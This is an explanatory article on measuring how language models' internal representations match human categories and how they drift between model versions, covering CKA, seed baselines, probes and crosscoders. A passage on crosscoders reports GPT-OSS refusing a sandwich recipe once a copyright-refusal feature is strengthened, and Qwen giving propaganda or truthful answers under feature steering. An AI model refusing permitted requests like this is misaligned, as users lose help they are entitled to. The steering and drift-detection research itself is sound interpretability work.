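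Earlier work relied on the probability a model assigns to a sentence, which is a poor guide to whether the event described is possible. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found conditions in which every model they tested did worse than chance. The models assigned a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from the brake than to some events that are merely unlikely, probably because "brake" often appears near "car". Lepori and colleagues' difference vectors worked on misleading sentences of this kind.

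In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat sentence probability at distinguishing every pair of categories tested, including on datasets that the researchers hadn't used to find the vectors. Smaller models gave mixed results. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports about 85% accuracy even for the two most similar categories, the unlikely and the impossible. The test is to tell apart two paired sentences, so guessing would be right half the time, and the task is easier than labelling a single sentence as impossible.

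The vectors also reflected disagreement among people. Lepori and colleagues described each sentence by its position along three of the difference vectors. They fitted a logistic regression to predict from these positions what share of people would choose each category, and tested it on held-out sentences. The table shows some results for Gemma-2-9B, with the same method applied to sentence probability for comparison.

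| Someone is about to… | People who said it was possible | Predicted from hidden states | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

In the Brown article, Michael Lepori describes this as the models assigning about 50% where people were evenly split. The percentage actually comes from the regression, which was trained on human answers to other sentences, while the model provides the sentences' positions. The result is still substantial, because the sentences people disagree about lie between the clusters of clear cases.

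Nonsense separated from the other categories first, both over the course of training and from the early layers to the later ones. The distinction between the unlikely and the impossible, which young children also find hard, emerged last. In a first test of whether the vectors affect model behavior, the researchers added them to the activations of two small models. The models then produced less plausible sentence endings, roughly in the expected order.

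### Sentences with the same words and different meanings

Language models' agreement with people also depends on the type of sentence. James Fodor, Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki showed this in an *eLife* study described in Infobae's *Un estudio con resonancias cerebrales* (2026). They wrote 108 English sentences, many using almost the same words to describe different events. For example, in one sentence an operator brings equipment to a director, and in another the director brings the operator to the equipment. Thirty people read the sentences in a high-resolution brain scanner, and the researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare the recordings with the representations of eight language models.

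Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, the language models matched people's ratings of similarity in meaning relatively well. Most of these pairs differ in their words, so a model can do well by tracking vocabulary. But when the researchers looked only at pairs with nearly the same words, the models' correlation with activity in the brain's language areas was about −0.05, according to *Мозг различает смысл предложений лучше языковых моделей* (2026), a Russian news report on the study. A hybrid model that explicitly encodes who does what to whom reached about 0.07.

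Both correlations are tiny, as one might expect with noisy brain recordings, so they are weak evidence of the size of the gap. But the behavioural data show the same pattern. The researchers collected similarity ratings from 486 people online, and the hybrid model matched these best for sentence pairs with nearly the same words. All eight language models treated sentences with swapped roles as more alike than people did.

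Answers and vectors differ here too. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the sentences directly, it could judge their similarity better than its vectors indicated. A model can evidently work out who brought what to whom when the task requires it, even if this has little effect on the overall distance between two sentences.

Lepori and colleagues' vectors reliably separated "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher". This is compatible with the previous finding if the difference occupies only a small part of the representation. Suppose one sentence is represented as (10, 1) and the other as (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, but the second number still distinguishes them. The laptop sentences also differ in plausibility, which the vectors were built to detect. Separating two equally plausible sentences about an operator and a director might require a different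 vector.

### Which parts of human category structure carry over

Language models reproduce the broad divisions between human categories, and even simple word vectors do this fairly well. Models above a modest size also represent the differences between likely, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events, and much of people's uncertainty about borderline cases. The clearest shortfalls are that models trained on text alone capture sensorimotor features less well, and that representations of sentences give too little weight to the roles of the people and things in them.

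Typicality can't yet be placed in either group. Published evidence shows that it is weak in the input layer and in layers chosen for clustering. A stronger test would treat typicality as Lepori and colleagues treated plausibility, by looking for a direction that separates robins from penguins and chairs from lamps, then checking whether it also orders fruits and vehicles as people do. If it did, language models would represent typicality, but it would contribute little to the overall distances between their representations. If no layer contained such a direction, the claim that language models miss the internal structure of human categories would be much more convincing.

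## Measuring what changed between two versions of a model

Representational drift is a change in how a model represents the same inputs from one version to the next. The right way to measure it depends on how the developer made the new version.

### Four kinds of new version

Developers often make a new version of a model by continuing to train the old one. Each layer then has the same units in the same order, and a given unit usually still responds to much the same things, so researchers can compare the two versions directly. They can subtract the old vector for an item such as "penguin" from the new one to see which items changed, or correlate each unit's activations in the two versions to see which units changed.

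Long training can weaken this correspondence. Researchers can check it with Procrustes analysis, which finds the rotation that best aligns the new arrangement with the old one. If that rotation is close to zero, the units still correspond. If a large rotation removes most of the difference, the layer has mainly rotated, and subtraction would exaggerate the change.

The weights of two versions can also be compared directly, but the size of a change reveals little about its content. In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses about 27 billion tokens of carefully chosen text. They trained one version of Granite 3.3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on a mixture with maths and code, and another on a mixture that also included science. The two mixtures changed the weights by 17.7% and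 17.5% of their original size, but the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of only 0.52, meaning they pointed in quite different directions. After the same reinforcement learning on maths and code, the version trained on science data scored 52.9% on a test of expert-level science questions, and the other scored 35.5%.

If the developer trains the new version from new random weights, the units of the two versions no longer correspond, so subtraction is meaningless. Researchers have to use measures that ignore rotation, such as CKA, Procrustes distance, RSA or shared nearest neighbours. They should also compare every layer of one version with every layer of the other, because a layer's closest counterpart may be higher or lower.

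If the two versions have different tokenisers or architectures, their vectors need more matching before they can be compared. For example, one tokeniser might split "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", while the other splits it into "unhapp" and "iness". After the first token, the two models have processed different amounts of text, so their vectors represent different inputs. After the last token, both have processed the whole word. Researchers should compare vectors at points where both tokenisers end a token, or average over the whole word or sentence. If the models have different numbers of layers, researchers can match layers by relative depth. If the layers differ in width, they should debias or calibrate the similarity scores, because ordinary CKA rises with the number of units.

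Prompt format is a related problem. A chat model is trained on conversations with markers around each message, while the base model it came from usually isn't. Giving both models the same plain text keeps the inputs equal, but that text is unlike the chat model's chat training data. If each model gets its usual format instead, the comparison is more realistic, but any difference could come from the input as well as the model. Reporting results from both comparisons is best.

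Outsiders can't read a closed model's activations. Some companies supply embeddings, which are vectors for whole texts, and the usual measures work on them. But the embeddings often come from a separate model, so a change in them may not reflect a change in the chat model. Outsiders can instead compare the two versions' answers, for example by giving both the same odd-one-out triplets. Answers vary from one run to the next, so they should run the old version twice to measure that variation. If the two versions agree on 80% of triplets and the old version's two runs agree on 82%, there is little evidence of a change.

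### What to compare drift with

To interpret a CKA of 0.90 between two versions of a model, researchers need to know how much two training runs differ when only the random seed changes. The seed sets the order of the training data and, if training starts from scratch, the starting weights. If two such runs have a CKA of 0.91 with each other, the seed alone could explain a score of 0.90 between the old and new versions. If the two runs have a CKA of 0.99, the new data or training method probably made a real difference.

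The seed baseline should match how the new version was trained. If it was fine-tuned from the old version, researchers should fine-tune the old weights twice, with different seeds. If it was trained from scratch, they should repeat the whole training run with a different seed. Few people can afford to do that with a large model, so they may have to estimate the baseline from smaller models of the same design.

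Resampling the inputs, as in the bootstrap, shows only how much the score depends on the choice of texts or pictures. Runwal and colleagues drew 20 samples of 100 texts from a set of 200. For the versions before and after reinforcement learning, the standard deviation of CKA was at most 0.0001. The score is therefore very stable across similar texts, but resampling texts cannot show how much a second run of reinforcement learning would differ from the first.

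Seed effects can be large. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), small Transformers learned geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as computing the distance between two of them. The models saw an arbitrary code for each city, not its coordinates. Park trained models with three seeds per task, and CKA varied substantially even between models that had learned the same task. Models trained on two tasks each varied less, and pairs with no task in common had an average CKA of about 0.85 in the middle layers. A seed baseline from one training mixture may therefore be wrong for another, and no fixed score works as a threshold for "changed".

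### What the checkpoint studies found

Runwal and colleagues computed linear CKA at every layer of three 8-billion-parameter language models. Granite 3.3 and LLaMA 3.1 are ordinary Transformers, while Nemotron-H mixes Transformer layers with another type. They gave each checkpoint the same text and averaged the vectors over the text's tokens. The table shows the lowest CKA at any layer for maths prompts and the share of 200 held-out maths problems that each version solved.

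| | CKA across mid-training | CKA across reinforcement learning | Solved by base model | Solved after mid-training | Solved after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | 0.63 | 0.9997 | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.78 | 0.9996 | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.41 | 0.9993 | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% |

Mid-training changed the representations substantially, but reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged by this measure. This drift does not measure improvement. Reinforcement learning raised the success rates of LLaMA and Nemotron-H by more than 21 percentage points each, while Nemotron-H's success rate fell during mid-training, when its representations changed most.

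The weights showed the same contrast. Mid-training moved Granite's weights about 580 times as far as reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning changed only about 5% of the weights by more than 1%. When Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base models, the weights changed by about the same small amount, but the models still solved almost none of the hardest maths problems.

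The paper concludes that reinforcement learning works within the structure that mid-training built. That may be right, but the study compared representations only on text the researchers supplied. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which in these models typically ran to more than a thousand tokens. Comparing only the prompts would not reveal a difference that develops while the model works through a problem.

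Fine-tuning can also cause a lot of drift. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small language models on Wikipedia text, the largest with 57 million parameters outside its embeddings. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about who did what to whom, and compared each model after every epoch (a full pass through the training data) with the same model before fine-tuning. CKA fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed stable.

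The models had already learned something about these roles in pretraining. Griffiths and Musolesi tested this by keeping the pretrained layers fixed and training only the word embeddings and a simple linear readout. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the correct answer, the largest model scored 44.7 this way, compared with 26.1 for a network with random layers and 65.8 for the fully fine-tuned model. Pretraining therefore supplied nearly half of the fine-tuned model's improvement over random layers. A low CKA shows that the representations have changed, but not whether the information in them is new.

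The contrast with *PRISM* doesn't show that reinforcement learning always preserves representations and supervised fine-tuning always disrupts them. The studies used models of very different sizes, one trained its models on a single narrow task, and neither included a seed baseline for CKA.

When one of Park's city models learned the task about angles, its representations first grouped nearby cities together, then formed a recognisable map. Park reports that the representations were essentially fixed after the first 15% or so of training, but the loss kept falling and the accuracy kept rising. The evidence for this timing comes mainly from plots of the representations and attempts to read off the coordinates, rather than from CKA. The later layers or the output step may have been learning to use the existing map, or the map may have improved in ways too small to see.

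### A change too small for CKA

Linear CKA can miss an important change because it gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose the old version of a model has two features at some layer. One separates questions from statements and has a variance of 100. The other separates safe requests from dangerous ones and has a variance of 1. The new version keeps the first feature exactly but replaces the second with an unrelated feature that separates formal text from informal text and also has a variance of 1.

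In the CKA formula, the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between the features of the two versions. Only the shared feature contributes, so the numerator is 100² = 10,000. The denominator is 100² + 1² = 10,001 in this case, because both versions have one feature of variance 100 and one of variance 1. Therefore

CKA = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999

The new version has lost the only feature that distinguished safe requests from dangerous ones, but centered kernel alignment (CKA) has barely changed. The feature accounts for about 1% of the variance, and squaring reduces its influence on CKA to about 0.01%.

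The effect is worse when many small features change together. If the model has one feature of variance 100 and a hundred features of variance 1, and the new version replaces the hundred small ones, half the total variance is new. But CKA is still 10,000 / (10,000 + 100), or 0.99.

| Measure | One small feature replaced | A hundred small features replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.99 |
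| Procrustes similarity | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA after whitening | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The same arithmetic applies to the scores in *PRISM*. In the two-feature example, CKA would still be 0.9993 if a feature with 2.6% of the main feature's variance were completely replaced. The high scores are good evidence that reinforcement learning left the models' broad arrangement of the inputs intact, but they can't rule out that smaller features were replaced.

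A small share of the variance in a model's activations can strongly affect its behaviour. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced some of a robot-control model's activations with approximations averaged over the 50 tokens that represent the robot's next actions. The reported reconstructions kept more than 95% of the variance, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% because the averages no longer distinguished approaching an object from handling it or finishing the task. This was an artificial change to one model rather than a new version, but a similarity score based on variance would have shown little sign of the failure.

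### Checks for smaller changes

Whitening removes the correlations between directions in the activations and rescales them so that every direction has a variance of 1. In the two-feature example, this gives the lost safety feature as much weight as the shared one, and CKA drops to 0.50. But whitening also amplifies noise, and it needs many more inputs than units. With 200 texts and 4,096 units, almost any two layers would match perfectly after whitening, for the same reason that canonical correlation fails. Researchers can reduce each layer to its main principal components before whitening, though this risks discarding the small feature they are looking for. The seed baseline needs the same processing, because whitened scores also differ more between runs.

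If researchers can name the concept they are worried about, a linear probe is more direct. They train it on the old version to separate, say, safe from dangerous requests, then apply it unchanged to the new version. This works only if the units in the two versions still correspond. If the old probe fails, they train another on the new version. If the new probe works, the information is still there but in a different direction. If it fails too, researchers can no longer recover the information with a linear probe, although they might with a more complex one.

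The choice of inputs can also increase a small feature's variance. Suppose the safety feature is 10 for a dangerous request and 0 for anything else. Its variance is about 1 if 1% of the texts are dangerous requests, and 25 if half of them are. When half the texts are dangerous requests, replacing the feature with an unrelated one of the same variance lowers CKA to 10,000 / 10,625, or 0.94. The score is still high, but the change is much easier to distinguish from a seed baseline of 0.999.

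In *PRISM*, the measured effect of mid-training depended heavily on the inputs. At Granite's last layer, the CKA between the versions before and after mid-training was about 0.89 for Wikipedia and general web text, but 0.63 for maths prompts. A comparison using only Wikipedia would have missed much of the change. LLaMA changed most on web text, so testing only the subject that the new training data covered could also miss the largest change.

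Items added between versions need to be tested separately, because comparing only the original items can't show whether the model has integrated the new ones with them. Park added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic to a model that had already learned seven tasks, by fine-tuning it on one task at a time. When the model learned the new cities through the angle task, it could also use them in the other tasks to a considerable extent, but when it learned them through the distance task, it could use them only for distances.

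### How a crosscoder finds what changed

Probes and chosen inputs help only when someone already suspects a particular change. Researchers can use a crosscoder to look for differences without choosing concepts in advance. It builds on the sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call each direction a feature and interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most. They might give it a label such as "dangerous request" or "French text".

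Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder reads the activations of both versions for the same text and produces a single list of numbers, the shared code. Each number fⱼ gives the strength of feature j, and nearly all of them are zero. Two separate decoders then rebuild the activations of the two versions from this code:

old activations ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(old) + a constant

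new activations ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(new) + a constant

The decoder vector dⱼ(old) is the direction that represents feature j in the old version, and dⱼ(new) is its direction in the new version. A crosscoder that has to rebuild both versions needs a long vector for a feature wherever that feature is in use. If the new version uses a feature and the old one doesn't, dⱼ(old) should shrink to zero. The relative decoder norm turns this into a score:

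Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼ(new)‖ − ‖dⱼ(old)‖) / max(‖dⱼ(new)‖, ‖dⱼ(old)‖)]

A feature whose vectors have length 2 in both versions scores 0.5, while one with length 2 in the new version and 0.1 in the old scores 0.975. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) classify features as shared if they score between 0.4 and 0.6, specific to the old version if they score below 0.1, and specific to the new version if they score above 0.9.

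### Why the L1 penalty labels shared features as new

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty to keep its code sparse. For each active feature, the penalty is the feature's strength times the sum of its two decoder lengths. Minder and colleagues showed that this penalty can make a feature look new when both versions of the model have it.

Shrinkage is one reason a crosscoder can label a feature as new when the old version has a weaker form of it. Suppose a feature contributes 3 to the new version's activations and 0.4 to the old version's. For each version, the crosscoder's contribution u minimises the squared error plus the penalty, (b − u)² + λu, where b is the true contribution. The minimum is at u = b − λ/2, or at zero if that would be negative. With λ = 1, u is 2.5 for the new version and zero for the old one, so the feature's score is exactly 1, which labels it as new.

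The other cause is that the penalty is the same whether the two versions share a feature or have separate ones. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and a decoder vector of length 2 in each version. The penalty for one shared feature is 1 × (2 + 2) = 4. The total penalty for two separate features, one for each version, is also 2 + 2 = 4. The crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into a "new" feature and an "old" feature without increasing the penalty. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose two directions were identical.

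To detect both problems, they measured how well each supposedly new feature could explain the old version's activations. Their method, latent scaling, multiplies the feature by the number β that best fits the activations. They calculated β for each version and divided the old version's by the new version's. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the new version, and a ratio near 1 means that both versions have it equally. They calculated separate ratios for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt, which reveals split features, and the part it missed, which reveals shrunken ones.

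The study compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, at a middle layer. With the L1 penalty, the crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as specific to the chat version, but most failed the test.

The fix, called BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active. Across a batch of texts, the crosscoder keeps only the strongest activations, 100 per input on average in this study, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes decoder length, so weak features don't shrink to nothing. Splitting a concept into two features now uses two of the allowed activations instead of one. Most of the features that the crosscoder trained this way labelled as chat-specific passed the test.

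Minder and colleagues also checked whether the labels identified features that help produce the chat version's answers. They took the 3,176 highest-scoring features from each crosscoder and split them in half by relative decoder norm. They added each half to the base version's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat version, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat version's own. For the opening tokens of a reply, the higher-scoring half from the repaired crosscoder closed 50% of the gap, and the lower-scoring half closed only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower.

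Many of the repaired crosscoder's features were easy to interpret. One responds when a user states something false, and another to questions about the model's own feelings or experiences. Several concern refusals but have different triggers. One of these responds strongly to a remark about disliking French people but not at all to a question about building a bomb. About 40% of the chat-specific features were active mainly on the markers that separate messages, so a comparison that leaves out the chat format could miss much of what chat training changed.

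The list of features is still incomplete. Over whole replies, the part of the chat version's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it rebuilt. The method also can't distinguish features that chat training created from existing features that it caused to respond to different texts. The main results come from one layer of one small model, although Minder and colleagues found similar effects of the penalty in Llama 3 models and in some models trained with reinforcement learning.

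### Crosscoders for different architectures

A crosscoder has a separate decoder for each model, so the two models don't need the same number of units. Jiralerspong and Bricken used this to compare models from different developers. They paired Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. They matched tokens across the models' different tokenisers, then trained each crosscoder on 100 million matched pairs of activations from the middle layers.

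Even with BatchTopK, an ordinary crosscoder tends to find shared features, because features that help reconstruct both models' activations reduce the total error most. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved 5% of the features for differences in advance, giving each of these a decoder vector for only one model. On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive.

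Real models have no such answer key, so the researchers tested whether a feature was exclusive to one model by trying to transfer it to the other, using a linear map fitted between the two models' activations. They added the feature to each model's activations while the model wrote a reply, and another language model judged how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved parts of the dictionary failed to transfer more often than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder.

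In Qwen, the method found a feature for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made the normally evasive model answer more truthfully. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS had an unexpected feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jam sandwich.

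These examples were selected because they worked. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features labelled as exclusive don't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend the method as a first screen. The results also depend on the random seed and on how many features are reserved. Across five runs that varied either the seed or the number of reserved features, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American one four times, but narrower features about topics such as Taiwan appeared in only two or three. A feature's absence from one run is therefore weak evidence that the models don't differ.

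An exclusive feature also doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama can represent the Communist Party's positions without having a single direction that matches Qwen's. When comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, dividing the dictionary may not help, since early experiments of this kind produced features in mirrored pairs. There is better evidence for using the BatchTopK crosscoder in that case.

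### Following single features through training

A crosscoder compares two versions, but a training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) tracked individual features in a small 12-layer image classifier over 300 epochs of training. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder, with 960 possible features, for each layer of each checkpoint they examined.

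To follow a feature, they recorded how strongly it responded to each of 50,000 test pictures, then looked for the same pattern of responses in another layer or checkpoint in two ways. They applied the original autoencoder to that layer or checkpoint, which works if the feature has kept its direction. They also searched the autoencoder trained on that layer or checkpoint for the feature with the most similar responses, which works even if the direction has changed. They kept the higher of the two rank correlations.

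They also calculated linear CKA between the ninth layer after one epoch and every other layer and checkpoint in the first 120 epochs. CKA showed one general trend for the whole layer, but the layer's features followed several courses. Some stayed in place, some spread across many layers, and others became easiest to detect in a different layer. CKA averages over the whole representation, so it can't separate these cases.

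Features moved mostly early in training and mostly towards earlier layers, with the average shift peaking at about two and a half layers. No more than about 4% of features moved deeper at any point. The deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly than the early ones. Griffiths and Musolesi instead found most drift in the deeper layers, but they measured how a trained model adapted to a new task, whereas Järve and colleagues measured how a network settled while learning its original task.

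The features also became more specific to categories. Of the features the study classified from the first epoch, 8% responded mainly to one category of picture, compared with 33% of those from the last epoch. CKA could have shown that the representations changed between those epochs, but not that they changed in this way.

Feature tracking has its own sources of error. Choosing the best match among 960 candidates biases the correlations upward. With 50,000 pictures, chance would add very little, but a feature for dogs could still match a feature for fur and be mistaken for the same feature. Autoencoders trained on the same activations with different seeds can also divide them into different features, so a feature may seem to vanish only because the next autoencoder split it in two. Järve and colleagues used one seed throughout and stopped training the autoencoders before they had fully converged.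 CKA doesn't depend on any of these choices and takes a fraction of the computing time, so it is still a sensible way to find the layers and checkpoints where individual features are worth tracking.

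## Whether newer versions move closer to human categories

To find out whether a new version of a model groups things more like people do, a developer needs three scores over the same items, comparing the old version with people, the new version with people, and the two versions with each other. The first two show whether agreement with people rose, and the third shows how much the model changed. Any two scores limit the range of the third but rarely determine its exact value.

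### The bound on three correlations

Listing the values of a dissimilarity matrix and subtracting their average from each gives an arrow in a space with one dimension per pair of items. The correlation between two matrices is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. A correlation of 1 means an angle of zero, and a correlation of 0.60 means about 53 degrees.

Two versions of a model can have the same correlation with human judgements even if the model changed between them. Suppose both correlate at 0.60. A correlation can be treated as the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so each version's arrow lies 53 degrees from the human one. The two versions' arrows could coincide or be up to 106 degrees apart, so the correlation between the versions can be anything from −0.28 to 1.

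Now suppose the versions correlate at 0.98 with each other, an angle of 11.5 degrees, and the old one correlates at 0.60 with people. The new one can lie between 41.7 and 64.6 degrees from people, so its human score can be anything from 0.43 to 0.75. In general, if two of the correlations are a and b, the third lies between

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)] and ab + √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

For an old version that scores 0.60 with people, the limits are:

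| Correlation between the versions | Lowest possible human score for the new version | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0.999 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 0.9999 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The extremes are unlikely in practice, because they require the whole change to point directly towards or away from the human arrangement. A change unrelated to the human arrangement would give the new version a score of ab, the middle of the range, which here is 0.98 × 0.60, or about 0.59. A score of 0.64 would mean that part of the change was towards the human arrangement.

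The bound holds only when all three figures are correlations of the same kind over the same pairs of items. For example, a CKA score between two versions on maths prompts does not limit how either version represents animals.

### A three-way design

A comparison of two versions should use the same items, the same people's judgements and the same readout rule for both. The rule can select a different layer in each version, for example by choosing the layer on half the items and scoring it on the other half.

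The test should use the difference between the two versions' human scores, with items and people resampled for both versions together. For triplets with two options, a simpler test looks only at the triplets where the versions disagree and compares the split with coin flips. Suppose there are 2,400 triplets and the new version matches the human choice on 24 more of them, a gain of one percentage point. If the versions disagree on only 100 triplets, the new one matches the human choice on 62 and the old one on 38. With coin flips, the standard deviation of the difference would be 10, so a difference of 24 is fairly good evidence of a gain. If they disagree on 900, the split is 462 to 438 and the standard deviation is 30, so the same difference is almost no evidence.

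Comparisons should report separate scores between categories and within them, because training that moves the representations of all the animals closer together and further from those of the tools could raise the overall score while scrambling the order among the animals. The human data should include some unpublished judgements, for reasons explained below.

### Within one pretraining run

Some developers release checkpoints from throughout a training run. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) applies RSA to 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B, two open language models. It correlates the distances between words in the input layer with people's ratings of word pairs. One of its datasets has 999 pairs rated by 500 people.

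In Pythia, agreement with those ratings came close to its final level within the first 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. Most measures of meaning and grammar had peaked or levelled off by about 15% of the way through training, but the vectors kept moving a good deal after that. Words of similar frequency continued to move closer together, and the pairs that did so the most were rare technical nouns and their plurals. Detecting both the plateau and the later movement requires a human score as well as a drift score.

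The later changes may still have matched human judgments, since people would surely also say that a rare noun resembles its plural. Standard rating sets contain few such words, so they could miss a real gain there. The result also concerns word pairs in the input layer, which is a poor guide to how a large model uses categories. Still, Shani and colleagues saw much the same timing in the later layers of OLMo-7B.

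The result also depends on the kind of human rating used. At the end of training, Pythia's distances correlated at 0.56 with ratings of similar things, such as a car and a truck, but at only 0.21 with ratings of related things, such as a car and a road. A new version could match one kind of rating better than its predecessor did while matching the other kind worse.

### Post-training and hidden states

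Early work suggested that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, brings the model's activations closer to human brain activity. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) used the activations of 25 models to predict brain scans of people reading or listening to stories and sentences. Instruction tuning improved the predictions by 6.2% on average. It didn't generally improve the match between the words a model rated as improbable and the words people read slowly.

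When Aw and colleagues trained one model on the same texts with the instructions removed, its brain score also rose, though by less, so part of the gain had little to do with instructions. Each experiment had only five to nine participants, and the researchers scored each model at its best layer. Participants did not sort or compare anything, so the study is only indirect evidence about categories.

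Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, came closer to the design above. They used 2,539 word triplets in which at least 17 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. A model's "choice" was the word whose vector had the higher cosine similarity to the third word's, at whichever layer agreed best with the human majority. Guessing would score 0.50, and the average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. These are some of the results:

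| Model | Hidden states before instruction tuning | Hidden states after | Answers to the question after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-4B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| OpenELM-1.1B | 0.81 | 0.80 | no valid answers |

The study has 14 such pairs of models. Five of them, the four Qwen models and Minitron, started at 0.67 or below and gained between 0.11 and 0.19. The other nine started at 0.77 or above and gained 0.01 on average. After tuning, all 14 were between 0.77 and 0.82. Instruction tuning seems mostly to have brought the five lower models up to the level the others had already reached.

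It isn't clear why those five started low. Their concepts may have been less human-like, or the readout may have suited them badly. Cosine similarity is sensitive to a few units with very large activations, and a single word with no context is unusual input for a base model. Comparing the versions with several readouts would help separate these explanations.

Linhardt and colleagues also checked whether the models' vectors separated the two options more clearly when people agreed more. The correlation was below 0.4 for every model, whatever its size. So the vectors were a poor measure of how divided people were, even in models that matched the majority as often as a typical person did.

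### Post-training and answers

Studies of what models say, as opposed to their hidden states, disagree about the direction of the effect.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models for 35,000 similarity choices each among 128 of the THINGS objects. They turned each model's choices into a 30-dimensional map and measured the share of variance in the human arrangement that it explained after Procrustes alignment. Instruction tuning predicted agreement with people better than any other property they tested, including size. It was associated with a gain of 0.13 in the share of variance explained, after adjusting for the other properties, and with a larger gain on a second set, of 213 emotion words.

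A few model families had checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Agreement tended to rise when models learned from example answers and again when they learned from preferences between answers. It changed little with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Studdiford and colleagues caution that there were too few checkpoints for a systematic test.

I would hesitate to call this a change in concepts, and the previous table shows why.

 

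The smallest Qwen model's hidden states matched the human majority 80% of the time, but its answers matched only 44% of the time. A model that is bad at answering questions gives noisy choices, and the noise makes its map less human-like whatever its concepts are. Instruction tuning may mainly have made the models better at the task. But it also pulled objects of the same category closer together and pushed different categories apart. Separate scores within and between categories would clarify this kind of change.

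Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using a much broader test. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. A model reads a transcript up to the point where a participant responds and is scored on the probability it gives to the participant's actual response. Post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every comparison, though the differences were small: 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images.

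A version that becomes more confident can keep its score on majority choices but get a worse average penalty, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to each person's choice. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 0.70 and one that gives it 0.95 both match the majority, but the average penalty is 0.61 for the first and 0.93 for the second.

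Overconfidence isn't the whole explanation, because Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also fell behind in accuracy, which a change in confidence alone wouldn't cause. The gaps were largest in reasoning and in the psychology of language. Post-training rewards correct reasoning, and people often reason incorrectly. Similarity judgements have no correct answer, so post-training may pull models away from people less on them. Post-training can help when it targets human behaviour. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller set of these experiments, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it hadn't seen.

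### Closer to the average, with less variety

People's concepts differ, and a model can approach the average person while losing that variety. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested this in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* with five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In most pairs, both models had some fine-tuning, but only one had also learned from human or AI preferences. They simulated populations by giving each model different personas or by making its output more random.

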